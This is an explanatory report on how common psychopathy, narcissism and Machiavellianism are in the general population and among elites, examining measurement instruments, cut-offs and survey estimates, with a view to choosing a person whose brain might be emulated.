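# How common psychopathy and other dark traits are in the population and among elites, and what this means for choosing a mind to copy

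## The dark traits, how they are measured, and the idea of copying a mind

Psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism are personality traits that share a common core: people high in them give little weight to the interests of others. Psychologists study them together as the dark triad. Much of the early counting took place in prisons, and researchers have since tried to estimate how common the traits are among the general public, managers, chief executives and politicians. These estimates matter to employers and voters. More speculatively, they would also matter if engineers could scan one person's brain, run it as software and give the copy a great deal of power, because they would help us judge how likely the chosen person was to be callous, grandiose or manipulative.

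The answer depends on how common the traits are in the person's group, and on whether the selection method favours people who have them. The first of these is the base rate, the share of the group that is high in a trait. Published base rates differ widely, and much of the difference comes from how researchers define and measure "high".

### Copying a person

A brain emulation, or upload, is a working software copy of a particular person's brain, and that person is its template. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which only has to give the same outputs as the original. An emulation has to produce those outputs through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the diarist's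 style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

That difference explains the appeal of emulation to some people who worry about AI. Nobody knows how to write down everything people value in a form a machine could follow, but a copy of a person would have that person's values without anyone having to list them. According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, an emulated human would in a sense be an aligned or mostly aligned AI, meaning one whose goals fit with human goals. The essay still opposes the research, and one risk it raises is that the emulated person would be both very powerful and cut off from humanity. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* mentions a more modest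 use of emulations, as a reference point for what humans value. In both cases, the emulation would have the values of the person who was copied, including any bad ones.

No one is close to doing this with a human. In September 2026 an international consortium published the largest brain map so far, the wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI doing much of the tracing, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many, and *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes modelling it as still out of reach. Running a map is a separate problem. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and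 showed a model of about 140,000 fly neurons steering a virtual body towards food. Learning, hormones and states such as hunger were largely missing, and the team set the links between brain and body by hand, according to Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Two weeks later researchers at the University of Washington made a digital fly body walk using the wiring of a nematode worm as its brain, so a fly that walks convincingly is poor evidence of a faithful copy. Eon's head of engineering said that its fly was not a full copy, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A Stanford team plans instead to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). By the definitions above, the result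 would be a simulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts the emulation of a human brain a few decades away.

### The traits and where they come from

Psychopathy has the longest clinical history of the three. In the 1940s the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described patients who seemed entirely normal. They had superficial charm, good intelligence and no delusions or nervousness, but felt no remorse, shame or love. He thought a psychopath might never break the law, but would lie, use people and drift through life without a plan. The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare kept much of this description but developed his checklist with prisoners. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (2021), a review from the Complutense University of Madrid, notes that Hare's version therefore gives more weight to crime and a deviant way of life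 than Cleckley's did.

Most definitions now combine callousness, lack of guilt and manipulation with impulsive and antisocial behaviour, and the two sets of features tend to occur in the same people. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on dark traits and power, treats this as mildly good news, since impulsive rule-breakers should find it harder to gain and keep a powerful position. Researchers also use the term "successful psychopaths" for people who score high on psychopathy and do well in life, often with the help of fearlessness, confidence or charisma. Whether such qualities belong in the definition matters because leaders are likely to score higher on a scale that counts boldness as psychopathic, even if they are no crueller than anyone else.

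Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance together with a need for admiration. Everyone has some of it. The dark triad literature mostly concerns the grandiose form, which involves arrogance and an expectation of special treatment. Narcissistic personality disorder (NPD) is a narrower psychiatric diagnosis for people who have enough narcissistic symptoms and are distressed or impaired by them. A conceited executive whose life is going well and who isn't distressed by his conceit may not qualify, even if his colleagues would call him a narcissist. Counting NPD diagnoses therefore doesn't identify the same people as counting high scorers on the trait.

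Richard Christie and Florence Geis brought Machiavellianism into psychology and published a book of studies on it in 1970. They turned the outlook of Machiavelli's political writings into statements and asked people how far they agreed. The trait combines a cynical view of people with a readiness to manipulate them strategically. It has no corresponding diagnosis. Patience most clearly separates it from psychopathy. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* (Mahadevan and Jordan, 2025) describes planfulness as one dimension of Machiavellianism and disinhibition as one dimension of psychopathy, so two equally exploitative people might differ mainly in whether they can wait.

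Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams named the dark triad in 2002, arguing that the three traits overlap but are distinct. Later researchers added sadism, the enjoyment of causing or watching others' suffering, and called the four traits the dark tetrad. In 2018 Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that all such traits have a shared source, which they named the dark factor, or D. They defined it as a tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense, along with beliefs that justify doing so. The case for D resembles the case for general intelligence, which rests on the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Similarly, people who are high in one dark trait tend to be high in the rest.

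Psychologists disagree about how much of each trait the dark factor (D) covers. Mahadevan and Jordan set out two views. On the first, D consists mainly of antagonism: the rivalrous part of narcissism, the meanness in psychopathy and the hostility in Machiavellianism. The remaining parts, such as boldness and the wish to be admired, distinguish the traits from one another but contribute little to the harm. On the second, the parts work together as a system that brings advantages in certain environments, so looking at antagonism alone misses how they work. If the first view is right, a vain and fearless candidate for copying could still be fairly safe, while a modest, cautious one who holds other people in contempt could be dangerous.

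### Raters, questionnaires and other people's opinions

The standard instrument for psychopathy is Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which dates from 1991. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case file and any other records, and then scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40. Eighteen of the items fall into four groups:

- **Interpersonal:** glib charm, a grandiose view of oneself, habitual lying and conning.
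- **Affective:** lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness and refusal to accept responsibility.
- **Lifestyle:** a need for stimulation, impulsiveness, irresponsibility, living off others and having no realistic long-term goals.
- **Antisocial:** poor control of temper, early behaviour problems, juvenile delinquency, violating parole and committing many kinds of crime.

The other two items, on promiscuity and short-lived marriages, belong to none of the groups. Most researchers call a person a psychopath at a score of 30 or more, and some use 25 to mark a high level below psychopathy.

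Much of the PCL-R's credibility comes from the files, because a rater who has read the police and school records is harder to charm. But few companies or households keep such records on anyone, so the test is hard to use outside prisons. It is also harder to apply there because three of its items concern juvenile delinquency, parole violations and criminal versatility. A person who scores zero on all three can reach at most 34 points, and the usual cutoff is 30. A ruthless person with a clean record can still reach the cutoff, but only if he loses no more than four points on the other items.

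In 1995 Hare and his colleagues published a shorter screening version, the PCL:SV. It has 12 items and a range of 0 to 24, and according to *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* it can be scored without outside records. The usual cut-off is 18, which is three quarters of the maximum, as on the full checklist. A score of 13 marks possible psychopathy. That is 54% of the maximum, compared with 63% for the lower cut-off on the full checklist (25 out of 40). A study that counts everyone above the short version's lower cut-off is therefore using a more lenient standard than its wording may suggest.

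Most research on ordinary people relies on self-report scales because they are far cheaper. People rate how well each statement in a list describes them. A typical statement from Christie and Geis's scale, the Mach-IV, is that the best way to handle people is to tell them what they want to hear. The Narcissistic Personality Inventory instead has people choose between paired statements, such as preferring to blend into the crowd or liking to be the centre of attention. In a blunter item from a large online survey of dark traits, quoted in *What is malevolence?*, people rate whether they "would like to make some people suffer" even if it meant suffering with them.

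Manipulative people may lie on a questionnaire, but a fair number may answer honestly if it is anonymous. Later studies found that people high in dark traits have at least partial insight into themselves and that many of them do not much like the traits, which contradicts Cleckley's view that psychopaths cannot see themselves as others see them at all. Honest answers are less likely when something is at stake, and people with psychopathic traits have proved better than others at faking a good score when they want to make an impression. A questionnaire that works in research could therefore fail badly as an entrance test for a position of great power.

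A less obvious problem is that the questionnaires and the checklists do not seem to measure quite the same thing. When researchers have used both on the same people, mostly offenders, total scores correlate at only about 0.29 to 0.44, so they share between 8% and 19% of their variation. For the interpersonal and affective traits central to psychopathy, some studies put the shared variation below 3%. The questionnaires also agree unevenly with each other, with correlations from 0.19 to 0.79. Not all of the questionnaires have a rule for who counts as a psychopath. Neumann and colleagues reported in 2012 how many adults were high on each of four facets of one questionnaire, but they did not specify how many facets a psychopath must be high on, so the Madrid reviewers had to leave the study out. The choice of instrument greatly affects the remaining estimates, with the same review giving a pooled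 prevalence of 4.5% across all instruments and 1.2% with the PCL-R.

A third approach is to have colleagues, subordinates, spouses or biographers rate the person on a standard form. This is often the only method available for the powerful or the dead. It does not rely on the honesty of the person being rated, but the rater's viewpoint affects the results. A subordinate may hold a grudge, and a biographer knows a public figure largely through documents and has usually formed an overall opinion before filling in the form. People high in dark traits also tend to hide them, and narcissists in particular can seem charming and likeable, so raters who know someone only slightly may miss a great deal.

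### Why there is no natural place to draw the line

Words such as "psychopath" suggest a separate kind of person. If there were one, counting psychopaths would only require a good enough test. Psychologists can check whether such a category exists with taxometric methods, which look for signs of it in ordinary test scores. In one version, researchers choose three signs of psychopathy, such as lying, callousness and impulsiveness. They rank people by how much they lie, divide the ranking into slices, and measure how closely callousness and impulsiveness go together within each slice.

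If psychopaths are a distinct type, the lowest slices contain almost no psychopaths and the highest contain almost nobody else, and the two signs should be only weakly related at either end. In the middle slices, which contain a mixture, the two signs rise and fall together because psychopaths tend to have both and other people tend to have neither. A graph of the relationship across the slices therefore has a hump. If the trait is a continuum, there are no separate populations to mix, and the graph stays roughly flat.

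*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* cites two taxometric studies of psychopathy by Guay and colleagues, from 2007 and 2018, in support of a continuum. The rest of the review's support comes from correlations between psychopathy scores and the Big Five, the standard model of normal personality, and between PCL-R scores and questionnaires written for ordinary people. Violence, crime and alcohol abuse, which are associated with psychopathy, are also related to those normal personality traits. None of this is proof, since a flat taxometric graph can also come from poor indicators, and the reviewers write only that the data "seem to support" a dimensional view. Still, the evidence consistently favors a continuum, and researchers start by assuming one for narcissism and Machiavellianism.

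The cut-off of 30 is therefore a convention, like the reading at which doctors call blood pressure high. A person who scores 31 is barely different from one who scores 29, and two careful raters could easily disagree by that much. Prevalence is the share of a group at or above a cut-off, so a prevalence figure is meaningless unless the cut-off is stated. Lowering the cut-off by a few points increases the number of people counted as psychopaths, even if none of them has changed.

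Prevalence is also different from a group's average, and the two can give very different impressions of the same data. The table compares two imaginary groups whose scores follow bell curves with the same spread. It shows how the share of people beyond a cut-off changes when the second group's average is slightly higher than the first's. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.

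| Cut-off, in standard deviations above the first group's average | First group | Second group, average 0.2 higher | Second group, average 0.5 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 21.2% (1.3 times as many) | 30.9% (1.9 times) |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.6% (1.6 times) | 6.7% (2.9 times) |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.26% (1.9 times) | 0.62% (4.6 times) |

A shift of 0.2 is small. The two curves overlap by 92%, and a random person from the second group scores higher than a random person from the first only 56% of the time. Yet the second group has nearly twice as many people above the far cut-off, because a bell curve drops by a larger proportion with each equal step away from the middle. The same small shift therefore makes a bigger proportional difference in the tail than near the middle.

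A profession may therefore have twice the general population's rate of psychopathy even though its typical member is almost indistinguishable from the public. Similarly, a study that finds only a slight difference in averages has not shown that extreme scores are equally rare in both groups. When choosing a template, the average matters most if each extra point on the trait makes a copied mind a little more dangerous, but the share of people with extreme scores matters more if they account for nearly all the danger.

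The tail is much harder to estimate because it depends on the spread as well as the average. A group with the same average as the first but a spread one tenth wider would have about 3.5% of its members beyond the second cut-off in the table, compared with 2.3% of the first group. Real scores also may not follow a bell curve. On the psychopathy checklists, most ordinary people score near the bottom of the scale, with a long thin tail above them, and the size of that tail can't be worked out from the average alone.

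## Psychopathy in the general population

Researchers have rarely used Hare's checklists outside prisons and hospitals. The best-known exception is a British survey that Jeremy Coid, Min Yang and colleagues, including Hare, published in 2009 as *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population of Great Britain*. It had two phases, a common design for counting something rare. In such a survey, interviewers first ask many people short screening questions, then give a long clinical interview to a smaller group, deliberately choosing more of the people whose first answers suggested a problem. Otherwise most of the expensive interviews would go to people without the problem. The researchers then give less weight to each person from an over-represented group, so that the results describe the whole population.

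The second phase covered 638 people aged 16 to 74 in England, Wales and Scotland, and used the PCL:SV. An estimated 0.6% of the population scored 13 or more, the cut-off for possible psychopathy, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 1.6%. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) puts the British rate at the usual cut-off of 18 at 0.1%. Since 0.1% of 638 is less than one person, that figure must result from weighting the sample, and even 0.6% amounts to about four people. The survey is good evidence that high scores are rare, but the wide confidence interval makes it a rough guide to how rare.

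Most of the population had no psychopathic traits. People with higher scores tended to be young and male. They were more likely to have been violent, attempted suicide, gone to prison, been homeless or become dependent on drugs. They also had more psychiatric problems, including panic disorder, which is surprising because Cleckley described psychopaths as free of nervousness. The high scorers were mostly people whose lives were going badly, and they resembled Hare's prisoners more than Cleckley's charming patients.

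A household survey leaves out people in prison, where high scores are far more common. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* reports that 15.7% of the PCL-R's reference sample of 5,408 men in American prisons scored 30 or more. About 0.7% of American adults are behind bars. If 15% to 25% of them are psychopaths, counting them would add between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points to the national rate, which is about as much as the household rate at the strict cut-off.

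The nearest American equivalent to the British survey is the community sample from the MacArthur study, a large project on violence among psychiatric patients that also assessed members of the public for comparison. *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) reports that 1.2% of that sample scored 13 or more on the PCL:SV and 0.2% scored 18 or more. Both rates are about double the British ones, but so few people scored high in either sample that the two results don't really conflict.

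The MacArthur scores also indicate how long the tail is. They averaged 2.67 out of 24, with a standard deviation of 3.50. If they followed a bell curve, about one person in 100,000 would score 18 or higher. The actual rate was one in 500, about 200 times as high.

### Where the 1% comes from

Popular accounts usually put psychopaths at 1% of the population. Selby (2018), in *Michael McCaul says 1 in 100 people is a sociopath*, traced the number after a Texas congressman used it on television. The congressman's office had taken it from a 2012 article in an FBI bulletin, which gave it as the rate among men. The article cited a 1998 chapter in which Hare had written "perhaps 1% of the general population". Hare told Selby that this was an informed guess. He had made a similar guess in an earlier book, *Without Conscience*, which put the number of psychopaths in North America at more than two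 million, according to Crime Library's *Dr. Robert Hare*. That was roughly 1% of adults in the United States and Canada at the time.

James Blair and colleagues reached nearly the same number by a different method in their 2005 book *The Psychopath*. They started from an estimate that 3% of men have antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based largely on law-breaking and disregard for other people's rights. Up to 80% of American prisoners meet the criteria for the disorder, but only 15% to 25% meet Hare's criteria for psychopathy. If about a quarter of men with the disorder are psychopaths, the rate among all men is a quarter of 3%, or 0.75%. This assumes that the proportion is the same outside prison as inside. It also leaves out psychopaths who don't have the disorder, including law-abiding ones.

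Hare also told Selby that later studies had supported his guess, and that around 1% of men would score 30 on the full checklist or 18 on the short one. The British and American surveys suggest a lower figure, since both found a rate of roughly 1% at the lenient cut-off of 13 and a much lower rate at 18. Even if every high scorer in the British survey had been a man, only about 0.2% of British men would have reached 18. A Canadian study of men by Robitaille and colleagues (2017) found 0.9%, which gives Hare's figure some support, but that is the highest rate of the three studies.

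Scott Lilienfeld, an Emory University psychologist who developed a rival measure of psychopathy, told Selby that the 1% figure was defensible but oversimplified, because it makes one person in a hundred sound different in kind from everyone else.

Recent papers still repeat the older estimates. *Is it good to be bad?* (2022), a review of whether psychopathic traits might be an evolutionary adaptation, gives a prevalence of 1% to 3% in the population. *Sex as a moderator in the associations between psychopathy facets and aggressiveness* (2025) gives 1% to 2% for men and 0.3% to 0.7% for women. Both papers take their figures from earlier work, so the figures are not new evidence.

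### Why 4.5% is not a population rate

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* reports a much higher pooled rate of 4.5%, with a confidence interval from 1.6% to 7.9%. The Madrid reviewers looked for published studies that had sorted adults outside prisons and clinics into psychopaths and others. They found 15, with 16 separate samples and 11,497 people. Rates in the samples ranged from 0% to 21%.

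Pooling works best when every study estimates the same underlying rate and the results differ only by chance. The reviewers tested this with a statistic called Q, which adds up how far each sample's result lies from the pooled result, relative to the error expected for a sample of that size. If all 16 samples shared one true rate, Q would be about 15, one less than the number of samples, but it was 575. I², the usual measure of heterogeneity, is the share of the variation that is not due to chance. Here it is (575 − 15) / 575, or 97%, so almost all the spread comes from real differences in who the researchers tested and how.

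Those differences were large. Seven of the samples consisted of university students, six of adults from the community, and three of people in companies and other organisations. Nine studies used self-report scales, five used the PCL-R or its short version, and one used an interview. Twelve of the 15 studies recruited whoever was convenient instead of drawing people at random, as Sanz-García and colleagues later pointed out. The pooled rates differ a great deal between these groups:

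| Studies or people | Pooled prevalence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| PCL-R or PCL:SV | 1.2% | 0 to 3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9 to 9.5% |
| Community adults | 1.9% | 0 to 5.0% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7 to 10.6% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6 to 15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5 to 5.9% |

The organisations had the highest rate, 12.9%, from only 668 people.

The 4.5% is an average over the studies in this review, so it depends on the mix of samples. Suppose a review pools ten community samples with a rate of 1.9% and ten student samples of the same size with a rate of 8.1%. The average is 5.0%. With 18 community samples and two student samples, it would be 2.5%, even though the rate in each group is the same. The population rate would be 4.5% only if students and company employees had the same weight in the population as in the review, and the different instruments measured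 the same thing. The confidence interval doesn't fix this, because it only describes the uncertainty about the average of studies like these.

In the review's analysis, the spread in results seems to come more from the samples than from the instruments. When each was analysed alone, the type of sample accounted for 52% of the variation between results and the type of instrument for 17%. When the reviewers put both into one model, the type of sample still mattered and the instrument narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Sixteen samples are too few to separate the two effects with any confidence, as the reviewers acknowledge. Country made no detectable difference, although North American prisoners tend to score higher than European ones.

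The high rate among students is harder to explain. Youth may partly explain it, since younger people also scored higher in the British survey. The reviewers suggest that a student's choice of subject could matter, and cite a 2015 study in which business students scored higher than psychology students on all four parts of a psychopathy questionnaire.

The 1.2% for Hare's checklists also combines different kinds of studies. Sanz-García and colleagues later averaged only the three that had tested community samples with one of the checklists at its usual cut-off: the British survey, the MacArthur sample and the Canadian study of men. The weighted average was 0.27%, or about one person in 370. This is about a seventeenth of the review's headline figure, although the review included all three studies.

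### Six definitions applied to the same people

Differences between studies are hard to interpret because both the people and the definitions vary. Sanz-García and colleagues (2022) applied different definitions to the same 682 Spanish adults. Between 2002 and 2004, these adults had filled in a 240-item questionnaire on normal personality, which measures the Big Five and 30 narrower traits, such as altruism, modesty and self-discipline.

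The researchers translated six accounts of psychopathy into lists of these narrower traits. A person counted as having a trait if they scored at least one standard deviation from the sample's average in the psychopathic direction, for example by being unusually low in altruism. For most definitions, "clinical" psychopathy required about three quarters of the traits on the list, by analogy with a score of 30 out of 40 on the PCL-R. A milder "subclinical" level required about 60%.

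| Source of the definition | Traits needed for the clinical level | Clinical | Subclinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analyses of personality and psychopathy | 10 of 13 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Traits on which three research methods agree | 8 of 11 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Hare's PCL-R | 9 of 12 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Lilienfeld's questionnaire, the PPI-R | 5 of 7 | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| The triarchic model (boldness, meanness and disinhibition) | 7 of 9 | 0.6% | 4.2% |
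| DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual | 6 of 7, plus 2 more | 0.0% | 0.3% |

No one is counted in both columns, so adding the two rates gives the share of people who reached at least the milder level. That total runs from 0.3% (two people) under the DSM-5 definition to 4.8% (33 people) under the triarchic one. The triarchic total may be so large because three of the definition's nine traits describe boldness: assertiveness, a lack of self-consciousness and calm under stress. A person with all three needs only one meanness trait and one disinhibition trait to count as subclinical, a standard that many confident people could meet.

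Sanz-García and colleagues put more weight on the clinical rates, which average 0.55%, and conclude that alarm about psychopaths in everyday life is overdone. The rates were at or below 1% under every definition, but the method made low rates likely. About 16% of people are at least one standard deviation beyond the average on any given trait. If the 12 traits in the PCL-R version were unrelated, only about one person in 100,000 would have nine or more of them to that degree. The observed rate of 0.4% shows that the traits cluster strongly, but requiring nine extreme traits at once still excludes nearly everyone.

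The Spanish rule is also stricter than the PCL-R, the checklist it is based on, because it gives no credit for partial traits. Someone can score 30 on the PCL-R with ten items fully present and ten partly present. Another weakness is that psychology students recruited the sample from their relatives and friends. Five of the 30 trait scales, including impulsivity, also had poor reliability.

### Men and women

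Most studies find more psychopathy in men than in women, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The pooled rates of 7.9% for men and 2.9% for women come from only six studies, and their confidence intervals overlap between 1.6% and 5.9%. One of the six, a Swedish study by Hagnell and colleagues (1994), estimated 8.2% for men and 3.1% for women, but the Madrid reviewers name it among the studies whose methods are most open to criticism. The evidence from prisons is firmer. Typical rates there, measured with the PCL-R and its short version, are 15% to 25% for men and 10% to 12% for women, a smaller ratio than in the pooled general-population figures.

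The Spanish sample showed no significant difference between men and women under any of the six definitions. Under the PCL-R version, 2.6% of the women and 1.0% of the men reached at least the subclinical level, or about ten women and three men. With so few cases, the study could have missed a real difference in either direction. The British survey had the same problem. Men tended to score higher, but the confidence intervals for the two sexes' prevalence rates overlapped. The Spanish definitions also count no crimes, which may matter. Men commit more crime than women, so a checklist with items on antisocial behaviour will tend to widen the gap.

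### The dispute over which figure matters

Some psychologists think the low figures miss psychopathic people who stay out of trouble. The scoring of the PCL:SV, used in both the British and the MacArthur samples, shows how this could happen. The checklist has three items each for interpersonal style, emotional coldness, lifestyle and antisocial behaviour, and each item is worth up to two points. Someone who is superficial, grandiose and deceitful, feels no remorse or empathy, and never accepts responsibility for his actions gets 12 points for those six traits. If he is also careful, reliable, ambitious, even-tempered and law-abiding, he gets no points for the other six items. His total of 12 is one short of the lenient cut-off, so the British survey would not have counted him even as a possible psychopath.

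This seriously limits how useful the figures are for judging the risk in choosing a template. The short checklist is best at identifying people with a long record of violence or a chaotic life, who would probably be ruled out early anyway. A patient and ruthless person would be more likely to remain a candidate.

Lilienfeld's model and the triarchic model avoid the problem by treating crime as a possible result of psychopathy instead of part of it. Hare's side replies that antisocial behaviour means more than crime. Babiak and colleagues argue that lying, ruthless use of other people and recklessness are antisocial in themselves, and that the clinical syndrome consists of all four groups of features at high levels over many years. On this view, the man who scores 12 has some psychopathic features but is not a psychopath. Babiak and colleagues also found that the four groups were strongly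 correlated in a sample of managers and other corporate professionals, few of whom probably had much of a criminal record. This is reasonable evidence for treating the features as one syndrome, but someone who has only the interpersonal and emotional features could still do a great deal of harm.

*Sex as a moderator in the associations between psychopathy facets and aggressiveness* estimates that about 93% of people with psychopathic traits are involved in the criminal justice system. If the people in the estimate were identified with a checklist that gives points for antisocial behaviour, the figure is high partly because of how they were selected. It would then be weaker evidence that law-abiding psychopaths are rare.

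The objection to the high figures is that researchers choose their own cut-off when a self-report scale has no validated one. Sanz-García and colleagues single out a study that set it at 1.5 standard deviations above the average. On any bell curve, 6.7% of people score above that point, whether the scale measures psychopathy or kindness. Such a cut-off can't show how common psychopathy is in the public, because choosing it fixes the percentage in advance. It can still be useful for comparing groups, since a profession in which 15% of people score above it does differ from the public.

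The Spanish results give this side some support. None of the six definitions counted crimes, and the clinical rates were still no higher than 1%. If the checklists gave low figures mainly because they emphasize crime, leaving crime out should have raised the rate considerably. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the strict Spanish rule could have excluded the same careful, law-abiding people by counting their self-discipline and caution against them.

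Another advantage of Hare's cut-off is that researchers have checked it against later behaviour. In 1988 Hart, Kropp and Hare reported on 231 men released from prison. Within three years, 80% of the psychopathic men had broken the terms of their release, while 25% of the others had gone back to prison. But the checklist counts past crime, which is a good predictor of future crime, so its success with released prisoners is weak evidence of what a given score means in someone who has never been arrested. Sanz-García and colleagues leave open whether the methods that produce low rates in the general population are more valid than those that produce high ones.

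## Narcissistic personality disorder in one American survey

The two best-known rates of narcissistic personality disorder (NPD) among American adults differ by a factor of six, and both come from the same interviews. The interviews were part of the National Epidemiologic Survey on Alcohol and Related Conditions (NESARC), a US government survey that covered mental disorders as well as alcohol use. In *Prevalence, Correlates, Disability, and Comorbidity of DSM-IV Narcissistic Personality Disorder*, Stinson, Dawson and colleagues (2008) estimated that 6.2% of adults had the disorder over their lifetime. In *Revised NESARC personality disorder diagnoses*, Trull, Jahng and colleagues (2010) applied a stricter diagnostic rule to the same survey. Their rule gives a rate of 1%, according to a worldwide review by Gawda (2026), *Narcissistic Personality Disorder*. In a country with about 210 million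 adults, the two rates correspond to 13 million and 2 million people.

Accounts of the survey also differ on its size. In the first wave, in 2001 and 2002, interviewers asked 43,093 people about seven personality disorders, but not NPD. They asked about NPD in the second wave, in 2004 and 2005, when they reached 34,653 of the same people. The smaller number is therefore the right one for NPD, although Trull and colleagues describe a survey of over 40,000. Gawda mentions an American study from 2004, with "more than 4300" people, that documented no NPD. This looks like the first wave with a digit missing, in which case it found no NPD because the interviewers didn't ask about it.

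The interviewers were experienced but had no clinical training. They read out 18 fixed questions about narcissistic symptoms and asked people how they had felt or acted most of the time throughout their lives, leaving out periods when they were depressed, drinking heavily or ill. They did not consult records or relatives. When researchers interviewed some people twice, the kappa for agreement on the NPD diagnosis was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If about 6% of people qualify, roughly 72% of those who get the diagnosis once would get it again.

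### Five symptoms out of nine

The American psychiatric manual, the DSM, lists nine symptoms:

1. a grandiose sense of self-importance
2. fantasies of unlimited success, power or beauty
3. a belief that one is special
4. a need for excessive admiration
5. a sense of entitlement
6. exploiting other people
7. a lack of empathy
8. envy, or a belief that others are envious
9. arrogance

A person needs any five of the nine symptoms to qualify for a diagnosis. Of the 256 combinations that qualify, 29 include neither exploitation nor a lack of empathy, so someone can have NPD without the two symptoms that would worry other people most. The list also leans heavily towards grandiosity, as *Can neuroscience help to understand narcissism?* points out. People with the vulnerable form of narcissism, who are touchy and ashamed of their own ambitions, may not qualify.

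For every personality disorder, the manual also requires that the symptoms lead to significant distress or impairment. Survey researchers still have to decide how many symptoms must do so. Stinson and colleagues required at least one symptom to have caused social or occupational problems. Trull and colleagues counted a symptom only if it came with significant distress or impairment.

An invented respondent, a sales manager called Daniel, tells the interviewer that he is more talented than his colleagues, often imagines running the company, belongs among exceptional people, needs a lot of praise, expects special treatment and is seen as arrogant. He says he once missed a promotion because of his arrogance, but the other five symptoms have never harmed him. Under the first rule he has NPD, because he has at least five symptoms and one of them caused trouble at work. Under the second rule only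 the arrogance counts, so he is four symptoms short. The table shows how the result changes with his answers.

| Symptoms Daniel reports | Symptoms that cause him trouble | No impairment rule | Stinson's rule | Trull's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | NPD | no NPD | no NPD |
| 6 | 1 | NPD | NPD | no NPD |
| 6 | 4 | NPD | NPD | no NPD |
| 6 | 5 | NPD | NPD | NPD |
| 4 | 4 | no NPD | no NPD | no NPD |

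The stricter rule also lowered the rates of other personality disorders. The share of people with at least one personality disorder fell from 21.5% to 9.1%, which Trull and colleagues found much closer to other recent surveys in the United States and Britain. NPD fell more sharply, by a factor of six compared with 2.4 for the overall share. One likely reason is that people rarely regard their own grandiosity as a problem. Part of the difference arises because someone with several disorders stays in the overall count until the stricter rule has removed all of them, and 63% of the people with NPD under the original rule had another personality disorder.

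### Who met the looser definition

Under the rule that Stinson and colleagues used, 7.7% of men and 4.8% of women had NPD. The rate fell steadily with age:

| Age | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 11.5% | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| 30–44 | 8.3% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| 45–64 | 7.0% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| 65 and over | 4.3% | 2.3% | 3.2% |

A lifetime rate shouldn't fall with age, since anyone who has ever had the disorder should still be counted. The wording of the questions may explain the decline, because a 70-year-old who was narcissistic at 25 and mellowed afterwards can truthfully say he hasn't been like that for most of his life. Stinson and colleagues think part of the decline is real, and cite a study in which about half of 20 patients no longer met the criteria three years later. But the survey compared people of different ages at one time, so it can't separate the effect of growing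 older from differences between generations.

Richer people were not more likely to have NPD. The rate was 5.3% among people with a family income of $70,000 or more and 7.4% among those with less than $20,000, but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for age and other characteristics. The rate barely varied with education. This is weak evidence about elites, because $70,000 is far below a chief executive's pay. The diagnostic rule also makes rich narcissists harder to find, because it excludes people whose narcissism has never caused them a problem.

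The researchers measured three aspects of mental functioning on scales with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. After they adjusted for other psychiatric disorders, men with NPD scored less than one point lower than other men on each scale. Two of the three differences were significant at the 5% level, but none met the stricter 1% level that the researchers had set for all their tests. The paper still concludes that NPD brings "considerable disability" among men, but narcissism itself seems to have done little harm to the narcissists, even in a group selected for having had some trouble.

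### Pooled and newer estimates

In a 2020 meta-analysis, Winsper and colleagues pooled community surveys from around the world and estimated the prevalence of NPD at 1.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 5.6%. For NESARC they used the lower figure, 1.0%. If ten surveys count about equally, using 6.2% instead would raise the average by about half a percentage point. *What is malevolence?* puts the prevalence of NPD at "at least ~2%". About 2% is a fair summary of the pooled result, but "at least" is hard to justify when the interval starts at 0.1%.

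The surveys in individual countries don't agree well either. Gawda reports rates of 0.8% in Oslo, 1.8% in Japan and 2.9% in Sweden, and no cases in a British sample of 626 people. In a simple random sample of that size, finding no cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%. The average for Western countries in Gawda's review is 1.23%, much nearer to the strict NESARC figure than to the loose one. Among prisoners, the rates range from 0.1% in Egypt to 68.8% in one Kenyan study. Most of that gap probably comes from how the researchers made the diagnosis rather than from real differences between prisons.

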